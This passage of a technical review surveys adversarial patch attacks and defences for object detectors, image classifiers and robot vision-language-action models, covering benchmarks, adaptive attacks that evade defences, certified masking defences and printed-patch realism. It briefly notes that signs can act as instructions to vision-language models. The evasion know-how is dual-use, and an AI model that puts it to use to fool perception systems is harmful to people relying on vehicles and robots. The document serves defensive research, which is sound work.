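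| Attack | SAC | Adversarial YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| TC-EGA | 58.2 → 71.4 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 68.5 → 85.3 |
| AdvPatch | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| GNAP (dog) | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (held out) | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
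| AdvTshirt (held out) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Every score improved. Zheng and colleagues put forward the average gain of 15.09 points, but more than 3 of those points come from one result, SAC's 67-point gain against AdvCloak. The median gain is 8.0 points, and the average for the two dog patches is 8.1. After retraining, NAPGuard did equally well against all five attacks in its training data, so the dog patches no longer had an advantage.

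The two attacks held out of training, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, are not naturalistic. The experiment therefore shows that a defence can learn to recognise particular dog-like patches, and that broader training helps against some unfamiliar conspicuous patches. It does not show whether a defence trained on dog-like patches would detect one that looks like a flower or a brand logo.

The choice of training patches also affects how well a defence works. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on Apricot, an older collection of 60 patches, its AP against AdvCloak fell from 52.2 to 43.9. SAC's AP rose to 63.2 after retraining on another collection, GAP, and to 71.3 after retraining on the new collection.

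#### Shape and size

The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also includes a dog-shaped patch and a cartoon-patterned one. The results provide little evidence that a familiar shape defeats find-and-remove defences in general. Five of the nine defences had higher AP against the cartoon patch than against the square T-SEA patch, but the comparison has no undefended figures for the cartoon patch, so that patch may simply have been a weaker attack. NAPGuard did 1 to 4 points worse on irregular shapes than on the square because it marks patches with rectangular boxes.

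Larger patches were easier to find but still left the detector with a lower AP, presumably because they covered more of the person.

### Printed patches and attackers who know the defence

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and captured 540 frames of them with a phone, at distances of up to 9 metres, angles from −90° to 90° and five light levels. The patches weakened with distance, and AP without a defence rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of straight on, and better in brighter light.

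Most defences that worked on digital images also worked on the prints, but many that had done worse than PAD on digital images did better than it on prints. PAD still detected and removed patches, but it also tended to mark people as patches and black them out, so the detector could not find them. PAD looks for areas that have little in common with their surroundings, and a person standing against a plain wall also fits that description, which may explain the mistake. This problem could not have been predicted from PAD's loss of 1.3 points on clean digital images. The researchers broke the results down by distance, angle and light but not by type of patch, so the trial doesn't show whether printed dog patches were harder to remove.

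Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, reusing those published by the designers of five of the defences and devising new ones for the rest. SAC failed badly. LGS was easy to evade with a smoother patch, since a patch can be smooth and still do harm. Jedi and Zmask held up better, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the clues these defences use to find patches. If high entropy or strong internal activity is part of what makes a patch work, an attacker who suppresses it also weakens the patch.

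PAD was the least affected. The adaptive attack against it was designed to make the patch match its surroundings in content and texture, but could not use gradients through Segment Anything. DIFFender was less affected than NutNet, probably because its random noise makes the attack harder to refine. PAD and DIFFender may have scored well partly because good attacks on them are hard to run, so a better attack method could change the ranking.

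GNAP and DM-NAP were not designed to evade any of these defences, as an adaptive attack would be, but SAC rarely detected their patches because they look natural. A defender who tests only garish patches may therefore overestimate how well a defence works, even against an attacker who knows nothing about it.

### Removing patches while a robot is moving

A robot has to find the patch again and again as the scene changes, and every wrong movement alters what it sees next. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the robot's own model to find the patch. RECLAIM adds no second vision model and needs no retraining. It works as follows:

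1. Record which parts of the camera image the model attends to over time, and discount the areas where the robot's arm and gripper should appear.
2. Try several edits on each remaining area that draws a lot of attention, such as blurring it, turning it grey or filling it in from its edges.
3. Keep the edit that best draws attention away from the area and makes the model more certain of its next action, provided that a different kind of edit has a similar effect on attention elsewhere. If no edit qualifies, leave the image alone.
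4. Reconsider the choice every 20 control steps, including edits that worked earlier.

In principle, this clue doesn't depend on what the patch looks like. A picture of a dog that captures the model's attention should stand out as much as a square of coloured noise. Zhu and colleagues did not test this on naturalistic patches.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which a robot controlled by OpenVLA completed its task. The runs covered 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO collection. UADA is the main attack, and the shuffled patch has the UADA patch's pixels in random order.

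| What the camera sees | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75 | 67.50 |
| Plain grey square | 67.92 | 59.17 |
| Shuffled patch | 69.58 | 61.25 |
| UADA patch | 0.00 | 52.92 |

RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to the attack and did better than PAD, which reached 40.83%. Against three other attacks, RECLAIM raised success rates from 0–9% to 38–55%.

The loss of 1.25 points without a patch combines gains on some tasks with a fall from 50% to 30% on the longest ones. That fall is only 4 of 20 runs, so it is uncertain on its own, but the longest tasks also fell by 25 points with the grey square and with the shuffled patch, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The grey square is more worrying for everyday use because it did no harm until RECLAIM was switched on. A harmless new object on the table could therefore make a defended robot fail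 some of its tasks.

RECLAIM's benefit also depended on the model. On another robot model, NORA, the attack reduced the success rate from 61.25% to 37.08%, and RECLAIM raised it only to 40.12%. Zhu and colleagues did not report an attack designed to evade RECLAIM, such as a patch that spreads its influence over several areas or sits close to the gripper.

#### Suppressing the patch inside the model

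In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the model and leave the camera image unchanged. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. They switched a patch on and off during simulated tasks and looked for the feature that most closely tracked its presence. A simple classifier monitors the model's activity, and when it detects a patch, the defence reduces that feature's contribution.

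The classifier caught the patch in over 81% of cases and raised a false alarm in less than 1%, but task success improved only modestly. When the patch appeared ten times during a task, success on a model called π0.5 rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. The gains in the other three tests were between 1.0 and 2.4 points and could be due to chance, given 500 runs per condition.

On clean scenes, π0.5 was unaffected, but the success rate of a smaller model, SmolVLA, fell from 41.4% to 36.6%. When the suppression was always on, success on clean scenes fell to 35.2% for π0.5 and 19.0% for SmolVLA, so the feature evidently helps the models when there is no patch. Horiba and colleagues made one patch per model and left unfamiliar attacks to future work. Since the classifier has to learn what a patch does to the model, it could share SAC's weakness against new kinds of patch.

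#### When removal comes too late

A robot misled by a patch may still fail its task even if a defence then removes the patch perfectly. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a patch mislead a simulated robot for a while, then removed it completely and let the same model continue controlling the robot with a clear view. They counted time from when the patch began to affect the robot's movements. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot still completed its task, for the longer of two sets of tasks.

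| Time before removal | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Equally large errors, random directions | Equally large errors, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds | 36.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 87.0 |

The last two columns show runs in which the researchers pushed the robot off course by the same amount without using a patch. The robot usually recovered from those errors, so their size doesn't explain the failures with the adversarial patch. The patch somehow led the robot into positions from which it was harder to finish the task. All the failures came from running out of time, and no object left the workspace. On shorter tasks, 39.3% of runs with the adversarial patch recovered after 2 seconds, compared with 85.4% to 93.3% in the three comparison conditions.

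Training the model to act correctly despite the patch also helps less when the retrained model takes over later. On the longer tasks, the retrained model completed 47.4% of runs when it took over after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% when it took over after 2 seconds. The original model completed 7.7% with the patch still in view.

These times are short compared with how long the defences take to run. RECLAIM averages 0.55 seconds per control step, and a full reconsideration takes almost 6 seconds. An accelerated version of PAD averages 2.4 seconds per step. The simulator pauses the scene while the defence computes, which isn't possible on a real tabletop. The success rates for both defences may therefore overstate how well they would work on a robot that has to keep moving.

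### Ordinary patterns with no hidden signal

Some misleading patterns contain nothing that a patch finder could separate from their visible appearance. Stereo cameras are a good example. They judge distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the cameras are B metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the point has shifted by d pixels between the images, then its distance is

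Z = f × B / d

Suppose that f is 1,000, B is 0.12 and a car ahead produces a shift of 12 pixels. The car is then 10 metres away. If the back of the car has identical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a match with the wrong stripe could give a shift of 16 pixels and a distance of 7.5 metres.

The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The system in the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small pattern in the right place can cause the error, and so can an ordinary fence, without any attacker.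 The press release doesn't state how often the attack worked.

The car has to know how far away the striped surface is, so finding and covering the stripes would not solve the problem. The Florida team instead changed how the system measures distance. For conventional algorithms, they added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong match, and they modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

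Readable signs, such as the misleading labels that Jia and colleagues tested, pose a similar problem. A vision-language model may treat the text on a sign as a fact about the scene or even as an instruction. The letters need no special texture, and a patch finder that removed all text would have the same drawback as a filter that made text unreadable.

Horiba and colleagues describe one possible remedy, a defence for CLIP called Dyslexify. It switches off the attention heads (small components that pass information between parts of an image) that carry written words to the model's overall summary of the picture. This makes CLIP harder to mislead with labels and needs no retraining. It suits a system that only has to recognise objects, but a delivery robot or self-driving car has to read some signs and ignore others.

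## What do training and guarantees designed for patches achieve?

The defences so far either target invisible changes or look for something unusual about the patch. A defender can instead start from the patch threat model, by training on patched images or by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer.

### Training on patches

Wu and colleagues' rectangle training fixes the rectangle's position first and then searches for a pattern. Rao and colleagues combine the two steps by testing the patch in other positions while still refining its pattern, so the network trains on patches that are harmful in both pattern and position.

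Both methods run the network several times to compare positions. That is affordable for a photograph with one main object, but a street scene may contain a dozen people, each wearing a patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT* (2025), replaced the trial and error with a single calculation, which made patch training practical for object detectors. Their method prepares each training image as follows:

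1. Inside the box around an object, pick a random position for a square whose side is 28% of the box's diagonal. Half of the objects get no square, which helps to preserve accuracy on ordinary objects.
2. Divide the square into 64 tiles, measure how strongly the detector's loss responds to small changes in each tile, and keep the 32 most sensitive tiles.
3. Change the pixel values in those tiles by up to 64/255 to raise the loss. Also change every pixel value in the image by up to 4/255, as in ordinary L-infinity training.
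4. Train the detector to find the objects in the altered image.

If the box is square, the remaining tiles cover about 8% of it. PBCAT uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the network's training, so it takes about as long as standard training.

#### Patches and adversarial clothing

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT mainly on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and measured how well it found people under three attacks. AdvPatch puts a patch on each person, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a whole outfit. AdvTexture repeats a conspicuous pattern across the clothes, and AdvCaT makes the pattern resemble ordinary camouflage. For the clothing tests, the researchers rendered a three-dimensional figure into photographs of real scenes.

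The table gives AP under attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence. AdvOD and MTD are two versions of L-infinity training for detectors.

| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
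| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered AP on clean photographs by only 0.8 points. On clean rendered scenes it raised AP by 6.1 points, but so did AdvOD, so training on patches was probably not the reason.

None of the ten defences that remove patches or filter their effects scored above 6.0 against either kind of clothing. Patch removers are designed to find a small region that doesn't belong, and there is no such region when the pattern covers the whole outfit. Removing all of the pattern would also remove most of the person. NAPGuard did much better in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker did not design the patches to evade it.

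PBCAT trains a detector against both patches and faint changes, but an outfit with the AdvTexture pattern still lowered the detector's AP from 92.5 to 60.2. In four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing, the detector found the people in most frames, but Li and colleagues gave no detection rates.

#### What the faint changes contribute

Li and colleagues then trained detectors with parts of the method left out.

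| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected tiles and faint changes | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

The last row appears to describe the same detector as the main comparison, although the detector's AdvTexture score in the main comparison is 60.2. A difference of a few points in these tables may therefore mean little.

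Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against patches, although training on rectangles had worked, so matching the attack's shape is not enough. One likely reason is that PBCAT places its squares at random, while Wu and colleagues looked for the most harmful position. When Li and colleagues kept the faint changes but chose the tiles at random, AP against AdvPatch was 59.0, compared with 77.6 when they chose the most sensitive tiles.

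Larger training patches did not solve the problem of adversarial clothing. In a version with 16 tiles, doubling the side length of the square training patch lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much information about the object for the detector to learn from the image. Raising ε in L-infinity training causes a similar difficulty, whereas faint changes expose the detector to an attack on the whole image and leave the object recognisable.

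#### L-infinity training alone

AdvOD was built for invisible perturbations, but it raised AP against AdvPatch by almost 19 points on Faster R-CNN. The result did not hold for two other detectors, FCOS and DN-DETR.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
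| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

AdvOD made FCOS much more vulnerable to the patch but less vulnerable to the clothing. It had the opposite effects on DN-DETR. Wu and colleagues saw a similar inconsistency between faces and road signs. The ordinary detectors were ready-made, so other differences in training may explain part of the change. Even so, a defender can't assume that L-infinity training will help a particular detector against a particular physical attack.

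PBCAT beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, but by varying amounts. On FCOS, it improved AP against AdvPatch by only 4.1 points. In another test, with small patches on 80 kinds of everyday objects, it was about 1 point better than AdvOD on both detectors.

### Two broken defences and the first guarantee

PBCAT's scores show how well it withstood the attacks Li and colleagues ran, and a stronger attack could lower those scores. Chiang and colleagues showed in 2020 how large such a drop can be by testing LGS, which smooths sharp texture, and digital watermarking, which blanks out regions where small changes would strongly affect the network's loss.

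ImageNet classifiers were 78% accurate with LGS and 56% accurate with digital watermarking against 42-pixel patches designed without regard to the defence. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 14% and 13% respectively. The attacker could place the patch only in a corner of the image, so an attacker free to choose the position might have lowered accuracy further.

Digital watermarking also did badly on images without a patch. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.3% on these images, compared with 59.3% on images with a patch designed without accounting for the defence. The defence always removes something, so when there is no patch it removes part of the object.

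These failures led Chiang and colleagues to develop the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation, which keeps track of the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take. Suppose that part of the first layer computes

0.5a − 0.3b + 0.2

from two pixel values, where b is 0.4 and the patch covers a. Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between 0.08 and 0.58. Similar arithmetic carries such ranges through every layer to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label, no patch in that position can change the answer. The evaluator repeats this for every position, of which a patch 5 pixels wide has 784 in a CIFAR-10 image.

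The calculated ranges are usually wider than the range of values the network can produce, because the arithmetic treats related numbers as if they varied independently. Keeping the ranges narrow requires special training, which takes a lot of computation. The best network classified 47.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and for 30.3% of the images its answer was both correct and guaranteed against the 5-pixel patch. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

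### Limiting how much a patch can affect

Levine and Feizi found a simpler way to get a guarantee. Their method, derandomized smoothing, has a classifier label the image from one narrow vertical strip at a time and takes the most common label. A patch can affect only the strips that overlap it.

If the strips are s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most m + s − 1 strips. On CIFAR-10, the classifier looked at 32 overlapping strips, each 4 pixels wide, so a 5-pixel patch could affect at most 8 of them. If 24 strips vote for "dog" and 6 for "cat", and the classifier abstains on the other 2, the patch can at worst move 8 votes from "dog" to "cat", which leaves "dog" ahead by 16 to 14. In general, the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. The classifier examines every strip, so this guarantee involves no sampling error, unlike the L2 radius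 from randomized smoothing.

This method guaranteed a correct answer for 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images, and its clean accuracy was 83.8%. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, which worked slightly worse than strips. ImageNet was much harder, since a narrow strip often shows too little to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object.

PatchGuard, a defence from 2021, limits a patch's influence inside the network. In most modern networks, the later features can each depend on nearly the whole image, so a small patch can corrupt all of them. PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, meaning that each feature depends on only a small part of the image. A small patch then corrupts only a few features, and PatchGuard combines the features in a way that limits the effect of the corrupted ones.

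Suppose that each feature depends on a window 17 pixels wide and that the windows start 8 pixels apart. An image 224 pixels wide then has 26 × 26, or 676, windows. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 6 × 6, or 36, of them. But no single feature can cover a whole animal or vehicle, which limits accuracy on ordinary images.

### Covering the patch without finding it

*PatchCleanser* avoids this loss by giving an ordinary classifier most of the image. It uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one is certain to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. The defender doesn't need to know which mask that is.

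In a simplified example, an image of a dog is a single row of 12 pixels. The attacker may control any two neighbouring pixels and has chosen pixels 5 and 6. Four masks, each 4 pixels wide, are enough to ensure that at least one covers both of the attacker's pixels, wherever they are.

| Mask | Pixels hidden | Patch hidden? | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | No | Toaster |
| B | 4–7 | Yes | Dog |
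| C | 7–10 | No | Cat |
| D | 9–12 | No | Toaster |

If all four answers agreed, the defence would return that answer. Here they disagree, so it checks each answer that differs from the most common one, "toaster". It leaves on the mask that produced the answer and adds each of the four masks in turn. If the answer never changes, the defence returns it. If no answer passes this check, the defence returns the most common one.

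The prediction "cat" fails the check because adding mask B to mask C hides the patch, and the classifier then outputs "dog". The prediction "dog" passes because mask B already hides the patch, and the other masks only hide more of the dog.

An evaluator can prove that this result doesn't depend on what the patch contains. Suppose that on the unpatched image the classifier answers "dog" under every combination of two masks, including two copies of the same mask. A wrong answer could then come out in only three ways, and none of them is possible:

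- All four masks could agree on a wrong answer. But mask B hides the patch, so at least one answer is "dog".
- A wrong answer could pass the second check. But this check includes mask B, which hides the patch and produces "dog".
- The defence could fall back on a wrong most common answer. But "dog" under mask B would then be one of the answers to check, and it would pass.

The same argument works whichever mask covers the patch. The attacker can know everything about the defence and still cannot change the answer.

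#### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet photographs and certified accuracy against one square patch that covers 2% of the image and can be placed anywhere in it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose classification no such patch can change. A vision transformer is a network that relates separate blocks of an image to one another.

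| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, vision transformer | 84.8 | – |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |

PatchCleanser lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy by less than 1 point, because the classifier usually gives the same answer under every mask when there is no patch. Certified accuracy is 22 points lower because an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. Each of the standard 36 masks is 64 pixels wide, and two of them can hide 16% of the photograph.

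The defence needs at least 36 predictions per image, and more when those predictions differ. It took about 0.67 seconds per photograph in the paper's tests. With fewer, larger masks, it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3% and clean accuracy to 82.7%.

The certified accuracy of 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack for a set of test images whose correct labels are known. It does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular new image, so a car's vision system cannot determine whether an unfamiliar sign is one it would classify correctly under attack.

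A weaker guarantee is easier to obtain. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, merely raises an alarm when it detects an attack, and its certified accuracy on the same task reached 74.3%. However, an attacker can make it raise the alarm constantly, which may be enough to stop a driverless vehicle.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs allow the patch to contain any pattern, so they apply equally to a picture of a dog, a brand logo and a square of coloured noise. Naturalistic patches therefore lose the advantage they have over a defence like SAC, which has to recognise the patch first.

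The guarantees depend on the patch's size. In the 12-pixel example, a patch on pixels 3 to 5 is one pixel wider than the guarantee allows, and no mask covers it completely. If the attacker can make the classifier output "toaster" under all four masks, the defence returns "toaster" without a second check. A patch on pixels 4 to 6 is just as wide, but mask B still covers it. An oversized patch therefore voids the guarantee, but the attack may still fail.

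A defender can plan for larger patches, but certified accuracy falls. The vision transformer's was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide, about 8% of the photograph, and 20.5% for one that covered a quarter of it. Accuracy on images without a patch stayed above 80% in both cases, so overestimating the patch size does fairly little harm there. But a printed patch takes up more pixels as the camera gets closer. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide at 4 metres is 64 pixels wide at 2 metres, so the defender also has to decide how close the camera may come.

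Shape matters too, because a square mask may not cover a long thin patch. *PatchCleanser* tests an attacker who can use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image. Six mask shapes were enough to cover all of these rectangles, but certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8%. Chiang and colleagues, using a network trained only on squares, found a smaller drop for 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, from 30.3% for squares to 25.1% for the worst rectangles.

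Several patches are harder to guard against than one large patch. Certified accuracy was 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each. The defence has to hide both squares at once, and the evaluator then has to check combinations of four masks.

Adversarial clothing falls outside most of these limits. A mask large enough to hide the outfit would also hide most of the person, so PBCAT is more useful there, even though its protection isn't guaranteed. Certified object detectors are also less advanced than certified classifiers. Li and colleagues describe them as slow and limited to very small changes, and Zheng and colleagues had to test them under tighter limits than the other defences.

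Researchers have extended these methods since PatchCleanser appeared in 2022. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions PatchCURE, which lets a defender trade accuracy against speed; PatchDEMUX, which covers images with several labels; and CertMask, which needs fewer masked predictions.

### A guarantee for robot movements

CertVLA applies double masking to vision-language-action models. A robot's model produces a short series of movements, each described by several numbers, and hiding any part of the camera image changes those numbers slightly. Exact agreement between masked predictions is therefore too much to ask, and Lu and colleagues replace it with a tolerance:

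1. In clean runs, measure how much adding mask j to mask i normally changes the planned movement. Call this normal change Q.
2. At each decision, divide the observed change by Q to get a score z. A score of 2 means that the movement changed twice as much as normal.
3. Look for a mask i whose planned movement keeps z below a tolerance τ (tau) whichever mask j is added, and carry out that movement.
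4. If no mask qualifies, carry out the movement from the best candidate and mark the whole run as uncertified.

To set the tolerance, Lu and colleagues calculate a score for each of a separate set of clean runs:

S = max over decisions of [ min over i of ( max over j of z ) ]

S is the smallest tolerance at which every decision in the run passes. In the main tests, the tolerance τ was roughly the median of these scores, so up to half of clean runs could fail to get a certificate. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but also allow the movements to differ more.

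The proof resembles PatchCleanser's. At least one mask covers the patch, and the chosen movement passed the check with every mask, so it is close to the movement the model would have planned with the patch hidden. This holds for any patch that fits within a square of the stated size in each camera view, even if the patch moves between decisions.

However, staying close to that movement doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. The model might have planned badly with part of the scene hidden, or small differences might add up until the gripper misses the object. Lu and colleagues therefore guarantee success only under the extra condition that every run within the tolerance succeeds.

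They tested the defence on four models in the LIBERO simulator, using patches and adversarial object textures from earlier attacks. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task and the percentage that both completed it and received a certificate.

| Model | Patch, completed | Patch, certified | Texture, completed | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
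| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Lu and colleagues calculated these certified percentages by counting certificates in runs under particular attacks. A different patch could make more decisions fail the check, and the robot would then carry out more movements without a guarantee, so the 94.0% for OpenVLA-OFT is not a worst-case success rate. PatchCleanser's certified percentage, by contrast, is calculated from clean images and is a minimum for every patch of the stated size.

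The evidence from a real robot arm is slight. π0.5 attempted a pick-and-place task ten times in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with both the patch and the defence. The defence's gain of two successes could easily be due to chance, and only three of the six successes with the defence had a certificate.

Checking every pair of masks may also be too slow for some robots. Lu and colleagues used 64 masks in some tests. With that many, one decision needs at least 65 predictions and can need more than 4,000, even though the defence drops a candidate as soon as it fails. Wu, Guo and colleagues' experiments on delayed patch removal suggest that a robot could lose some of the protection if the scene changes while it waits for these predictions.

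### Do patch defences stop invisible changes?

The masking proof gives no protection against an imperceptible perturbation, because no mask covers a change spread over the whole image. Even together, two of PatchCleanser's standard masks leave at least 84% of the image exposed. The perturbation can still affect the prediction on every masked image, so the classifier may give the same wrong answer each time.

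Derandomized smoothing has the same weakness, since an invisible change can reach every strip at once. Levine and Feizi's defended classifier was much more accurate than an undefended one against patches, but somewhat less accurate when they attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with small L-infinity changes. This fits the limited protection that rectangle training gave against invisible changes.

A defender who expects both patches and invisible perturbations has to prepare for both, as PBCAT does by including perturbations of up to 4/255 in its training. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem raises the possibility that these goals conflict, but in PBCAT's case, training on the faint perturbations also improved protection against patches.

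## Do results on digital images hold for printed patches?

Most results so far come from patches pasted into digital images. ImageNet-Patch, for instance, shifts and rotates its patches but doesn't print them. A pasted patch reaches the model with exactly the pixel values its designer chose, while a printed one first passes through a printer, a real scene, a lens, a sensor and the camera's software.

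### Between the printer and the model

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much printing alters a patch by printing three patches on an industrial printer and photographing them with three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed from the digital original. This percentage counts even the smallest change, so it makes the effect of printing look larger than it is. When the team photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, 78.26% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. The largest difference in any pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 brightness steps out of 255 for the prints and 75 for the unchanged scene, although a slight misalignment at an edge could also produce a large value.

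Distance removes fine detail. A patch w metres wide at a distance of Z metres fills

f × w / Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a patch half a metre wide fills 50 pixels at 10 metres and 12.5 pixels at 40 metres. If the designer drew the pattern on a grid 250 cells wide, each camera pixel blends a row of 5 cells at the shorter distance and 20 at the longer one.

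Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this loss in computer-rendered drone images of vehicles with a patch on the roof. Against one model, the attack succeeded in 69.1% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also depended on viewing angle, which squeezes the pattern in one direction, falling from 28.9% when the camera was within 10° of straight overhead to zero beyond 60°. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

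The camera's software then adjusts colour and contrast, and often sharpens and compresses the picture. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites research showing that differences between cameras can strongly affect whether a patch works. In a video, all these conditions also change from frame to frame, so a patch may fool the model in one frame but not the next.

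Pasting skips these losses and therefore usually overstates an attack. A poor simulation can also understate it, because a patch designed for the wrong conditions is weaker than the real conditions allow. Shrestha and colleagues compared patches limited to a generic set of colours with patches limited to the colours measured from their own printer. In simulation, the printer's colours raised the success rate from 65.5% to 77.5% on one model and lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% on another.

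### Simulating pose and lighting on road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, a benchmark from 2023, tried to make pasting more realistic. They used 14,651 road signs in ordinary street photographs and worked out for each sign how a patch on it would look:

1. Match points on the sign's outline to a flat template of the same shape, which shows how the camera's viewpoint distorts it.
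2. Compare the brightness values of the photographed sign with those of the template to estimate a contrast α and a brightness β.
3. Distort the patch in the same way as the sign, and change each of its pixel values P to αP + β.

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, a white patch pixel (1.0) becomes 0.6 and a black one (0.0) becomes 0.1, so the patch has half its original contrast.

To check the method, the team photographed 44 road signs with and without a printed patch, then compared the real patches with simulated ones. The typical error in pixel values was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check did not test whether a printed patch fools a detector as often as a simulated one.

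Hingun and colleagues also ran a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work, in which they placed an artificial picture of a sign on a street photograph and rotated the sign by up to 15°. The table gives attack success rates in percent, excluding signs that the detector missed without a patch. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it the wrong label. The small patch is 10 inches (25 cm) square, and the large attack uses two patches, each 10 by 20 inches.

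| Detector and patch | No defence, simple test | No defence, REAP | Patch training, simple test | Patch training, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, small | 73.1 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| YOLOF, small | 88.6 | 38.9 | 73.4 | 12.7 |
| DINO, small | 56.9 | 28.0 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, large | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, large | 100.0 | 86.1 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO, large | 96.4 | 83.5 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

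The simple test overstated the attack's success rate in every case, by 29 to 50 points for small patches on undefended detectors. Lighting accounted for much of the gap. Removing the lighting adjustment raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, while removing the perspective adjustment had a smaller effect. This is compatible with the small effect of time of day in Shrestha and colleagues' test, because they compared different kinds of daylight rather than patches with and without realistic lighting.

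Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. But the large patches still defeated undefended detectors more than 80% of the time. The team argued that patches this large draw attention, which may make them less of a threat in practice, though a visible sticker doesn't necessarily look suspicious.

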